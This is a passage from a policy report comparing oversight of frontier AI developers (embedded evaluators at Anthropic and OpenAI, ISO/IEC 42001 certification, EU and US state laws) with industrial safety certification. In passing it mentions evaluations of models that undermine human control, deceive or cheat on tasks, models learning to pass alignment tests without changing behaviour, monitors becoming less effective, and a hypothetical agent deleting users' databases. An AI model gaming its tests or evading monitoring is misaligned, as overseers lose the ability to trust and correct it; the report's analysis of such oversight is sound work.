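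This is a serious objection to relying on product certification alone, because a certificate for a released model would not cover an internal research model like the main one behind that incident. But a company assessment wouldn't replace a certificate for the release, because assessing the company gives only weak evidence about any particular version.

### What embedded assessors can see

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to do so with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's other evaluators, including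 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison describes METR's access fairly, but Anthropic invited METR and, unlike a bank with its examiners, can ask it to leave.

OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, as it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

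| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether they try to, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with a later assessment of monitoring planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
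| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The embedded assessments at OpenAI are pilots with narrow assignments. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and the nonprofit Transluce's pilot will last six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they will reveal little about how people misuse products such as GPT-6 Astra.

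Depending on the assignment, the assessors can examine OpenAI's source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the investigations but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes two of the restrictions. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale.

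The Hugging Face incident suggests why these restrictions could matter. One team saw the agents' message board, and managers handled the later outage. An assessor who could read both groups' messages might have connected the two events, while one limited to approved contacts would have needed to know whom to ask.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Even the restricted version of these evaluations gives assessors more to examine than exida's auditors had when they remotely audited the pressure transmitter. But embedded assessors have to decide for themselves what to look for, whereas exida's auditors had a standard and a list of engineering changes.

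### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will publish two reports on its work. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also request a delay before an assessor publishes.

Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the system's logs show the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company keep some awkward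 facts out of the report.

Anthropic's terms with METR are stronger in one respect. Anthropic can't veto the findings, and it can demand redactions only within categories of sensitive information set in advance. But Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories, EconoTimes reports.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

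Industrial certifiers publish even less, as the brief public report on the transmitter's surveillance audit showed. But the transmitter's buyer can rely on a published standard and on an accreditor with the right to inspect the certifier's files. METR's readers have neither. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what to make of it. A second expert might have interpreted it differently, but no accreditor can send one to examine it.

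### How independent the assessors are

Donations fund METR, so it doesn't depend on audit fees the way exida or Gujarat's auditors do. But developers have given it free access to their models, which it uses for its research as well as its evaluations. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

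In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that these protections aren't enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

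In two successive published reviews, METR told Anthropic that a report's evidence was inadequate, which counts somewhat against the charge of leniency. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because developers choose the assessors, agree the scope with them and decide whether to invite them back. The evidence from Gujarat and from supplier audits suggests that auditors do better work when the firm they audit can't choose them. An assessor that wants to continue its research has a reason to avoid losing access, even if it isn't paid.

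Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be very useful, but ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certifiers to sell consultancy to their clients, so a firm that helped debug a model's training could not properly certify that model.

The table compares both arrangements with a surveillance audit under exida's accredited scheme.

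| | Surveillance audit | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One certified product, its changes and its failures | Risks across the company, including unreleased models | Agreed questions, mostly about training and internal use |
| Access | The manufacturer's records and procedures | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected systems, data and approved staff |
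| Frequency | Every three years | Ongoing | Pilots, two of them lasting six weeks and four months |
| Independence | The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier, which an accreditor checks | Anthropic chooses; donors fund METR; no accreditor | OpenAI chooses; assessors disclose conflicts; no accreditor |
| Publication | A certificate and a short summary | Reports that Anthropic can redact in set categories | Reports that OpenAI can ask to redact or delay |
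| Power to withdraw approval | The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate | None | None |

If METR found that one of Anthropic's models was dangerous, it could publish that finding, but acting on it would be up to Anthropic, its customers or a regulator.

### The White House Accord

Leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Critics have objected that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as one.

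That leaves developers a lot of room, as the first months show. METR's staff at Anthropic have nearly the same access as employees, and their job is very different from that of Goodfire's researchers, who mainly help OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Presumably, a developer could also claim to meet the commitments by having a small consultancy read a few documents. For a product certifier, the published scope of its accreditation defines the job.

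### What the law requires

Beginning in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act every year. This is more frequent than the transmitter's three-year cycle, and a developer that dislikes the findings can't end the audits.

However, the audit's scope is narrower than that of a product certificate. Much of what the auditor checks will be the developer's own published framework, so a developer with weak thresholds could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. A substantial modification doesn't trigger a new audit, so a developer that replaced its weights a month after a yearly audit could have 11 months before the next one. The Act also requires an audit rather than a certificate, so an auditor who finds a violation has no approval to withdraw.

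The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

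These powers exceed a certifier's, but the Commission has no duty to examine each model on a schedule. Its evaluations are closer to an investigation after a complaint than to a surveillance audit, and a model that attracts no suspicion might never be evaluated.

In the EU, more regular outside testing comes from the voluntary code of practice, which asks developers to use qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. Developers are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it means a shortage of qualified evaluators can remove the check altogether.

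### Grading the audits

These checks differ so much that readers can learn little from the word "audited" about what an assessor did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system | The best current practice |
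| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | They take less for granted and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the result | Not yet feasible |

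The October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims relied on one document from the company, so it would rank low on this scale. METR's later work inside Anthropic seems to have moved towards AAL-2, because it involved much more non-public information and covered the whole company. OpenAI's pilots go beyond AAL-1 in access, but each covers a narrow question, and some findings depend on OpenAI confirming what its employees said.

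None of these checks approaches AAL-4. At that level, an auditor would have to detect a company willing to falsify its records, as PIP was when it secretly used industrial silicone. An AI developer might have to prove that its logs were complete and that it had done no training runs on computers the auditors never saw.

AALs and SILs both have four ascending grades, but a SIL grades how reliably a safety function must work, while an AAL grades the audit. An AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a model was dangerous, and a safe model might have had only an AAL-1 audit. If a developer advertised a model as "AAL-2", a customer who knew SILs from industrial equipment could easily mistake this for a safety rating.

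The closer counterpart in IEC 61508 is its requirement that functional safety assessors be more independent at higher SILs. Scrutiny under that rule depends on the risk in the particular plant. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the developers closest to the state of the art. This is a reasonable substitute while nobody has set an acceptable level of risk, but it could subject a harmless product from a leading developer to more scrutiny than a dangerous one from a smaller firm.

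They also propose that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, examine major releases and incidents as they occur, and automatically monitor fast-changing parts of a system. The October review's conclusion of low risk would then lapse once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model, even if the next review was months away.

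Even with a higher grade, an auditor would still not know what evidence should count as enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes this objection to the whole discussion of auditing, and argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may have taught the model to do well on those tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

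If Cotra is right, auditors with access to every log could still disagree about whether a model was safe. Outside researchers would first have to develop better methods, and they need to see the evidence to do so. Redactions like those in METR's October assessment therefore do harm beyond that assessment, because they withhold material that researchers could use to develop a future standard. Transmitter makers can keep their failure records private with less harm, since engineers agreed long ago on how to analyse them.

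## How far has accreditation for AI assurance got?

Accreditors in North America, Europe and Australasia have accredited firms to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic obtained such a certificate in January 2025, and its certifier can suspend it. But no accreditor oversees the groups inside Anthropic and OpenAI that assess models.

### From a new standard to accredited certifiers

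ISO and IEC published the ISO/IEC 42001 standard in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ANAB, the US accreditor, opened a programme for the standard in January 2024. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* reported that 15 certifiers had applied by the summer of 2024. ANAB accredited the first certifier, the American compliance firm Schellman (2024), that September.

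Accreditors in other countries followed. Canada's had accredited MHM Advisory by September 2025, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). On November 17, the British certifier BSI (2025) announced that UKAS, the UK's accreditor, had accredited it, as well as the Dutch accreditor. BSI was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for this work. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) calls the accreditation the world's first, but Schellman's came 14 months earlier. BSI gained accreditation from ANAB too in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). By September 2026, JAS-ANZ, the joint accreditor of Australia and New Zealand, had accredited four certifiers, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

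These lists overlap, so adding up the accreditors' totals would exaggerate the number of certifiers. BSI has three accreditations for the same work, and Schellman was among the first seven certifiers that UKAS was assessing in September 2025, when another 12 were applying.

The first accreditation came quickly, nine months after the new standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already set out how to assess certifiers of management systems, and many of those certifiers had audited information security in much the same way. There were also many potential clients. In a survey by BSI, which sells the certificates, 26% of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. One of the first clients of A Good Certification Group, an Australian certifier, was a firm that advises other companies on cyber security and AI risk. A certifier can practise on many such clients, which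 would not be possible in a scheme for frontier models.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The first bodies to certify AI management systems did so before there were international rules specific to that work. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for these bodies, appeared in July 2025, six months after Anthropic received its certificate. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1. Canada's accreditor accredited MHM Advisory against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then moved the firm to the final text.

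India's accreditor reproduces the new clauses in a checklist for applicants, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. An auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work involving AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
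- at least ten days of auditing or three management-system audits in the past five years, under a more experienced auditor

The auditors' knowledge also has to match the client. Certifiers define a "technical area" by the type of AI, such as language processing or computer vision, by its use, such as fraud detection, or by both. Together, the auditors must understand machine learning and be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. That last skill would be useful at a frontier developer. After an agent deletes users' databases, for example, an auditor might ask who approved its permissions and what testing that person had seen.

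Still, one year of AI-related work is a low minimum for judging a frontier developer. An auditor could meet it with a year on a fraud detection system, without ever having tried to get past a model's safeguards. The lead auditor may not have audited AI management before either. The standard requires experience of at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough instead.

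Other clauses protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under another name, such as "assessment". It also may not outsource the certification work, so a certifier with no one who can test models couldn't hand that part of an audit to an organisation such as METR. It could contract an individual expert, who would work alongside one of its auditors.

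Before the audit, the certifier also has to ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need this material, the audit can't take place until the client arranges access. A certifier is supposed to refuse the job if it can't get the access it needs, unlike OpenAI's embedded assessors, who have to work within the access they negotiated. But the certifier decides what it needs, and one anxious to keep a client may decide it needs very little.

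### How long an audit takes

Certifiers that compete on price have a reason to spend less time on each audit, as some of Gujarat's pollution auditors probably did. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this by prescribing how to calculate audit time. The contents list in ISO's preview (2025) shows a mandatory annex on audit time, followed by nine pages of worked examples. A certifier may divide the hours among its auditors as it likes but may not reduce the total, and it must add time to check that any problems it finds have been corrected.

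The audits are fairly short. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, the first stage, which covers the design of the management system, typically takes one or two days. The second, in which auditors interview staff and examine how the system works, takes about one to three weeks. At the upper end, the two stages take 17 working days, or about 400 hours for three auditors. The single cyberattack test described earlier, with ten testers working 200 hours each, would take 2,000 hours. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can establish whether a developer carried out such a test, but the auditors don't have time to repeat it.

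### Surveillance under the certificate

Auditors return at least once a year, more often than for the pressure transmitter, and repeat the full audit in the third year. Anthropic's next full audit should therefore be due by January 2028 if its certificate follows the usual cycle. At each visit, auditors review the company's internal audits, complaints, changes since the last visit and corrections of earlier problems. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must also adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI and justify the programme it chooses.

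Between visits, the client must promptly report changes that could affect its management system. The examples in NABCB's checklist include a new owner, the departure of key staff and major changes to processes, but not a new model. A developer that replaced its model's weights but approved the release through its usual process might have nothing to report, although nearly all the earlier tests of the model would be out of date.

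Outsiders can prompt a check too. If someone complains about a certified company, the certifier has to consider whether the company's management system is working, and it may audit at short notice or unannounced. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the victim could complain to the developer's certifier without having to show deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the management system has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements. Suspension wouldn't take the model off the market, but it might worry corporate customers who had asked to see the certificate.

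The standard also requires certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent, for their own liability, in proportion to the revenue of the companies they certify. A certifier that moved from certifying small consultancies to certifying a frontier developer would need much more cover. But product liability is excluded, so people harmed by a certified developer's model couldn't count on this insurance.

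### Which frontier developers hold the certificate

CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM as holders. Each certificate has a scope, and the scopes differ.

Anthropic received its certificate from Schellman (Anthropic, 2025), which ANAB had accredited four months earlier. The company lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broader scope that covers models as well as products. Google Cloud announced an accredited certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and its *ISO/IEC 42001* lists what the certificate now covers. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* gives the scope at Microsoft, and Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* gives the scope at IBM.

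| Developer | AI covered by the certified management system |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, through which other software uses Claude |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and Security Copilot |
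| IBM | The Granite family of open models |

OpenAI's certificate covers it as an "AI producer" and an "AI provider". The Cloud Security Alliance explains that a producer designs and trains models, while a provider offers AI systems to others. A company certified only as a provider might have had no outside check on how it trains its models. Even OpenAI's certificate may not cover a model that the company never meant to sell, like the main one behind the Hugging Face incident.

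OpenAI's security page doesn't name the certifier. A customer who wants to check the certifier's accreditation, or an outsider who wants to complain, has to find the name elsewhere. A certificate is easier to check when the holder publishes the certifier's name, as Anthropic did, or points to a public register, as Google does.

The same model can come under two certificates. OpenAI's covers how it manages the models it trains, and Microsoft's covers how it manages OpenAI models on Azure. Two sets of auditors may therefore review procedures for managing the same model without either testing the model itself.

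### What the certificate leaves out

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't mean that any model has been found safe. ANSI says the standard "does not certify products or services". ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the holder to label products, and clients may not refer to the certificate in a way that implies a product has been certified.

Companies' announcements can blur what a certificate covers. Google writes that its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified", and the report on Microsoft describes Azure AI Foundry Models as certified. A reader could easily take either statement to mean that an auditor had tested the models. CEPA states more clearly that the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias.

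Google also notes that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls. Its annex lists 38, and each company records which of them apply in a statement of applicability. Auditors then check that the company identified the controls its risk assessment called for and that it follows its own policies. One developer could require attack tests with 200 hours per tester before every release and another only two hours, and both could be certified if their auditors accepted the risk assessments behind those rules. As with developers' published frameworks, the company largely sets the requirements it has to meet.

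A reader can therefore learn little from the certificate about the risks that METR examined. A year after its certification, Anthropic published the February 2026 risk report, whose evidence METR found inadequate. This doesn't show that Schellman made a mistake, because it had to judge whether Anthropic had a working process for managing AI risks, and a company can have one and still publish a weak argument.

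The certificate still gives a business that buys AI some assurance that someone at the developer is responsible for risks and keeps records that an auditor has examined. An unaccredited certificate gives less assurance, since nobody has checked the certifier. BSI warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers, and Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns about cheap unaccredited offers. Both have a commercial interest in these warnings because they sell accredited certificates, but the Delve allegations suggest that the worry is reasonable.

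### Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act

EU law provides for outside assessment of some AI systems themselves. The assessors are notified bodies, the same type of organisation as the one that certified the quality system of the breast implant maker PIP. A national authority designates them under the AI Act. An applicant can support its application with a certificate from the country's accreditation body but can submit other evidence instead, so a notified body need not be accredited.

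Notified bodies have a limited role. They assess some biometric identification systems, as well as AI in products that already need a notified body under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system.

When a notified body does assess a biometric system, the procedure resembles the transmitter's certification. The body reviews the provider's quality management and the technical documentation for the particular system. It audits the provider periodically and can ask for further tests or withdraw the certificate. Europe has therefore already written a law that combines product assessment with surveillance for much of what this procedure covers.

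That law won't have much effect for some time. The main obligations for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Notified bodies also have to pass their own assessment first, and BSI was still being evaluated in November 2025. The technical standards are late as well. CEPA reports that the first European standard written to help companies comply with the Act appeared in July 2026 and covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document quality control. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create that presumption.

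General-purpose models fall outside this system because the Act classifies AI as high-risk mainly by its purpose, and these models have no single purpose. Their developers have separate duties, which the Commission enforces with the powers described in the previous section, but no notified body has to approve a model before its release. If a company builds software on GPT-6 Astra to help doctors interpret scans, a notified body may have to assess that software and could ask how the underlying model affects the results. It would have no reason to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a power station.

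### The UK's roadmap

In its September 2025 assurance roadmap, the UK government left certification of AI products out of scope and concluded that the market wasn't mature enough to benefit fully from accreditation. It chose to start with the people who do assurance work. UKAS summarises the government's commitments as making AI assurance more of a profession, strengthening skills frameworks, improving information sharing and setting up an innovation fund. It puts the UK market at £1 billion.

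Two and a half months later, BSI announced its UKAS accreditation. The two events are compatible because UKAS accredited BSI for one kind of audit, which has a published standard. The government was considering AI assurance as a whole, which includes many tests and evaluations that have no agreed standard. An accreditor can't judge whether an assessor applies a method properly if experts don't agree on the method.

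An accreditor can help a field mature by starting work in it. UKAS learned from a pilot in which it watched audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. In Canada, a pilot began before ISO/IEC 42001 was final. As a result, the accreditor tightened its evidence requirements and clarified what auditors need to know. The pilot also showed that companies need inventories of their AI, records of where their data came from, and better control over changes and over models they obtain from others. Some of these lessons would have been hard to learn by waiting. For frontier models, an accreditor could learn more from a small pilot with one developer and a narrow requirement than from another year of consultation.

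### Schemes that assess the AI itself

Besides auditing organisations, Canada's pilot had a second track, more relevant to frontier releases, in which assessors reviewed particular products and services that use AI. They followed ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, and draft rules on evidence and sampling. The accreditation programme that came out of the pilot covers only management systems. But one of the pilot's main lessons was that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. Sartoretto writes that where the risk is higher, certifiers should combine it with a sector- or application-specific scheme that has testable criteria. Food safety and forestry already have such schemes.

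ISO says that ISO/IEC 42006 can likewise form part of a wider scheme for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. A frontier scheme could therefore use the existing certificate for the developer's management and add a product certificate for each release. The product certificate still needs requirements, such as the limit on successful cyberattacks suggested earlier, and someone with the authority to set them.

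A private scheme called AIUC-1 has started certifying AI agents without waiting for accreditors, and it requires new tests every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that a major frontier model came out about every 110 days, so quarterly testing would cover most models before their successors arrived. If a model were released at a random point in the quarter, its first test would come about 46 days later on average, compared with about six months under a yearly schedule. A scheme for frontier models would also need tests triggered by changes to a model.

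AIUC-1's weakness is that it approves its own auditors. If it approved a lenient one, no accreditor would be in a position to notice, and the scheme's operators have a reason to keep both auditors and their clients happy if they want it to grow. AIUC-1 has a partnership with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, whose members issue SOC 2 reports. But the AICPA isn't part of the international accreditation chain, and accountants' long experience of auditing companies' controls doesn't qualify them to test a language model by attacking it.

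### Accredited testing of models

A laboratory could be accredited to test AI models without certifying them. The relevant standard would be ISO/IEC 17025, which accreditors use to assess laboratories that test industrial products. ANAB's AI programmes are for certifiers of management systems and certifiers of people, not testing laboratories. Singapore has emphasised testing more than many countries, but CEPA describes the country's approach as voluntary. The result of a voluntary test has an accreditor's backing only if the laboratory's accreditation covers that particular test.

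Some tests of models would suit accreditation well. Suppose a laboratory sends a fixed set of 10,000 dangerous requests to a model whose safeguards miss 1% of them. It should count about 100 failures, and a second competent laboratory that sampled requests in the same way should usually get a count within about 28 of the first. If the second laboratory counted 300, an accreditor would have good reason to look for a mistake. The same kind of check exposed the false pollution readings in Gujarat.

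Expert attacks are harder to accredit than the fixed test, because a second team might find a weakness that a competent first team missed. An accreditor could check the testers' qualifications, hours and records, and could give them a model with known flaws to see how many they find. Finding eight of ten planted flaws would show some competence, but only at finding the kinds of flaw that somebody already knew how to plant. With the fixed test, a developer that knows the 10,000 requests can train its model to refuse exactly those, so the laboratory would have to keep them secret, replace them regularly, and show that each new set was as difficult as the last.

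## What happens without an accreditor for frontier AI, and what could fill the gap?

Even if accredited laboratories ran fixed tests, nobody would check the people who attack a release by hand or the people who judge whether a developer's evidence is good enough. Almost anyone can offer to do that work, and developers mostly hire whomever they like. When two assessors disagree, no organisation is responsible for finding out why.

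### Two auditors with opposite verdicts

Suppose a developer hires two auditors to check whether a new release could help someone carry out a cyberattack. One sends a fixed set of 10,000 dangerous requests and passes any release that answers fewer than 1% of them. This release answers 60, or 0.6%, so it passes. The other has ten skilled testers spend 200 hours each trying to get a working attack from the release, and fails it if any of them succeeds. If such testers succeed about once per 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one success in 2,000 hours is 1 − e⁻², or 86%. One of them does succeed, so the release fails the second audit.

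Both auditors did their work properly but disagree because they defined a safe release differently. Without a certification scheme, even an accreditor could not say which definition applies. The developer can publish the result of the fixed test and truthfully call the release independently audited.

The developer could improve its chances of passing the attack test by paying for fewer hours of testing. An auditor who spends 100 hours instead of 2,000 has a 90% chance of finding nothing, so the developer could get a lenient audit even from an honest auditor.

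Even if the method and hours were fixed, an audit's result would still depend partly on luck. Each 2,000-hour audit of this release has a 14% chance of finding nothing. If the developer commissioned five such audits from different firms and published only the favourable ones, it would have a 52% chance of getting at least one clean report. An accreditor that assessed the five firms separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. To prevent this selective publication, a scheme could make developers register every audit before it begins, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Outsiders could then see which audits never led to a published result. Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and those terms could require registration.

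### Poor auditors, foreign audits and lawsuits

Germany's accreditor can withdraw a certifier's accreditation, but in most places nobody could do the same to an AI auditor that approved releases it had barely examined. Its clients would have no reason to complain. Its reputation might suffer eventually. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that a single fraud can destroy a financial auditor, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But that happened only after Enron's investors had lost their money. An AI auditor could also keep its good reputation for years, since a poor test has no visible consequence until somebody exploits the weakness it missed.

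Developers also have no equivalent of the arrangement that lets Emerson sell one certified transmitter in many countries. If five governments each required their own 4,000-hour audit of a release, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 testers for a year. They would repeat one another's work instead of examining other models. One of California's new laws directs a state agency to accept audits made for substantially similar requirements where practicable. The agency would still have to judge whether a foreign audit was any good, which accreditors normally establish through peer evaluation.

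It is also unclear who pays if an audited model causes harm. French and German courts disagreed about the certifier's liability for the PIP breast implants, even though EU law had defined the certifier's role. A court would have more trouble with a frontier model because there would be no accepted method to compare the auditor's work with. In March 2024, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, suggested that independent evaluation of AI may depend partly on exposing auditors to liability, and called for the government to bring together legal experts on the question.

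Some legal liability would make auditors more careful. Too much could drive out a donor-funded organisation such as METR, which presumably couldn't pay for the damage from a billion-dollar cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, but someone would again have to decide what those practices are.

### The case against accrediting now

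The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed California's plan to designate AI auditors. It argued that assessment methods still differ with the type of system, the risk and the purpose, so official approval could favour particular methods too early. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports part of this argument, saying it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

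A good method can also become less useful quickly. Suppose an accreditor had approved a test in early 2026 that relied on reading models' written reasoning. The test would have lost some of its value within the year, as models became harder to monitor. The accreditor could have revised the test, but developers might have kept displaying certificates based on the old version.

Formal rules could also exclude some of the best evaluators. Someone who has defeated a developer's monitors may never have audited a management system, so they might not qualify as an auditor under ISO/IEC 42006. Cost could be another obstacle. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of California's auditor register, cites a state agency's estimate that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors shared that cost, each would pay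 $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small non-profit.

Functional safety also developed before it had accreditation, and it still relies partly on unaccredited certificates. However, a transmitter's buyers are often engineers who can recognise a weak certificate, while most people at risk from a frontier model can't judge an audit report.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) illustrates a problem with waiting. The analysis lists several California bills that included mandatory AI audits at some stage, none of which had become law with the requirement intact. It quotes a letter from the state's Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, which called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors first needed standards, credentials and oversight. The Business Software Alliance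 wants legislators to decide where audits are necessary before they set up a system to govern auditors. Legislators who followed both recommendations could never begin, because each step would have to wait for the other.

The worry that rules will lock in weak methods applies mainly to rules about how to test a model, and much less to rules about how auditors behave. Whether an auditor owns shares in the developer, keeps its records or discloses what it didn't examine will matter just as much for the next model. A government could enforce such rules now and leave the choice of test open.

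### Is only the AI content missing?

The Business Software Alliance also thinks California should build on existing national and international accreditation. There is a good argument for this, since accreditors already know how to witness an audit or suspend a certifier, and their quick start with ISO/IEC 42001 suggests they can move into a new field fast. On this view, they need only a scheme with AI-specific requirements.

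The hardest gap to fill, though, is in the standards themselves. The Alliance notes that the ISO/IEC committee on AI has published more than 20 standards, but none of the field's established standards gives a certifier a suitable requirement for a frontier release. Even an accredited scheme that copied functional safety certification exactly could also let developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

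For high-risk uses, the Alliance would rather have companies run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems. These steps can reveal problems early, but they are first-party assessments, so they don't help an outsider who doubts the company's account.

### California's register and designated auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, although it belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed them.

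AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what an auditor must file, including:

- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
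- its operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are reliable

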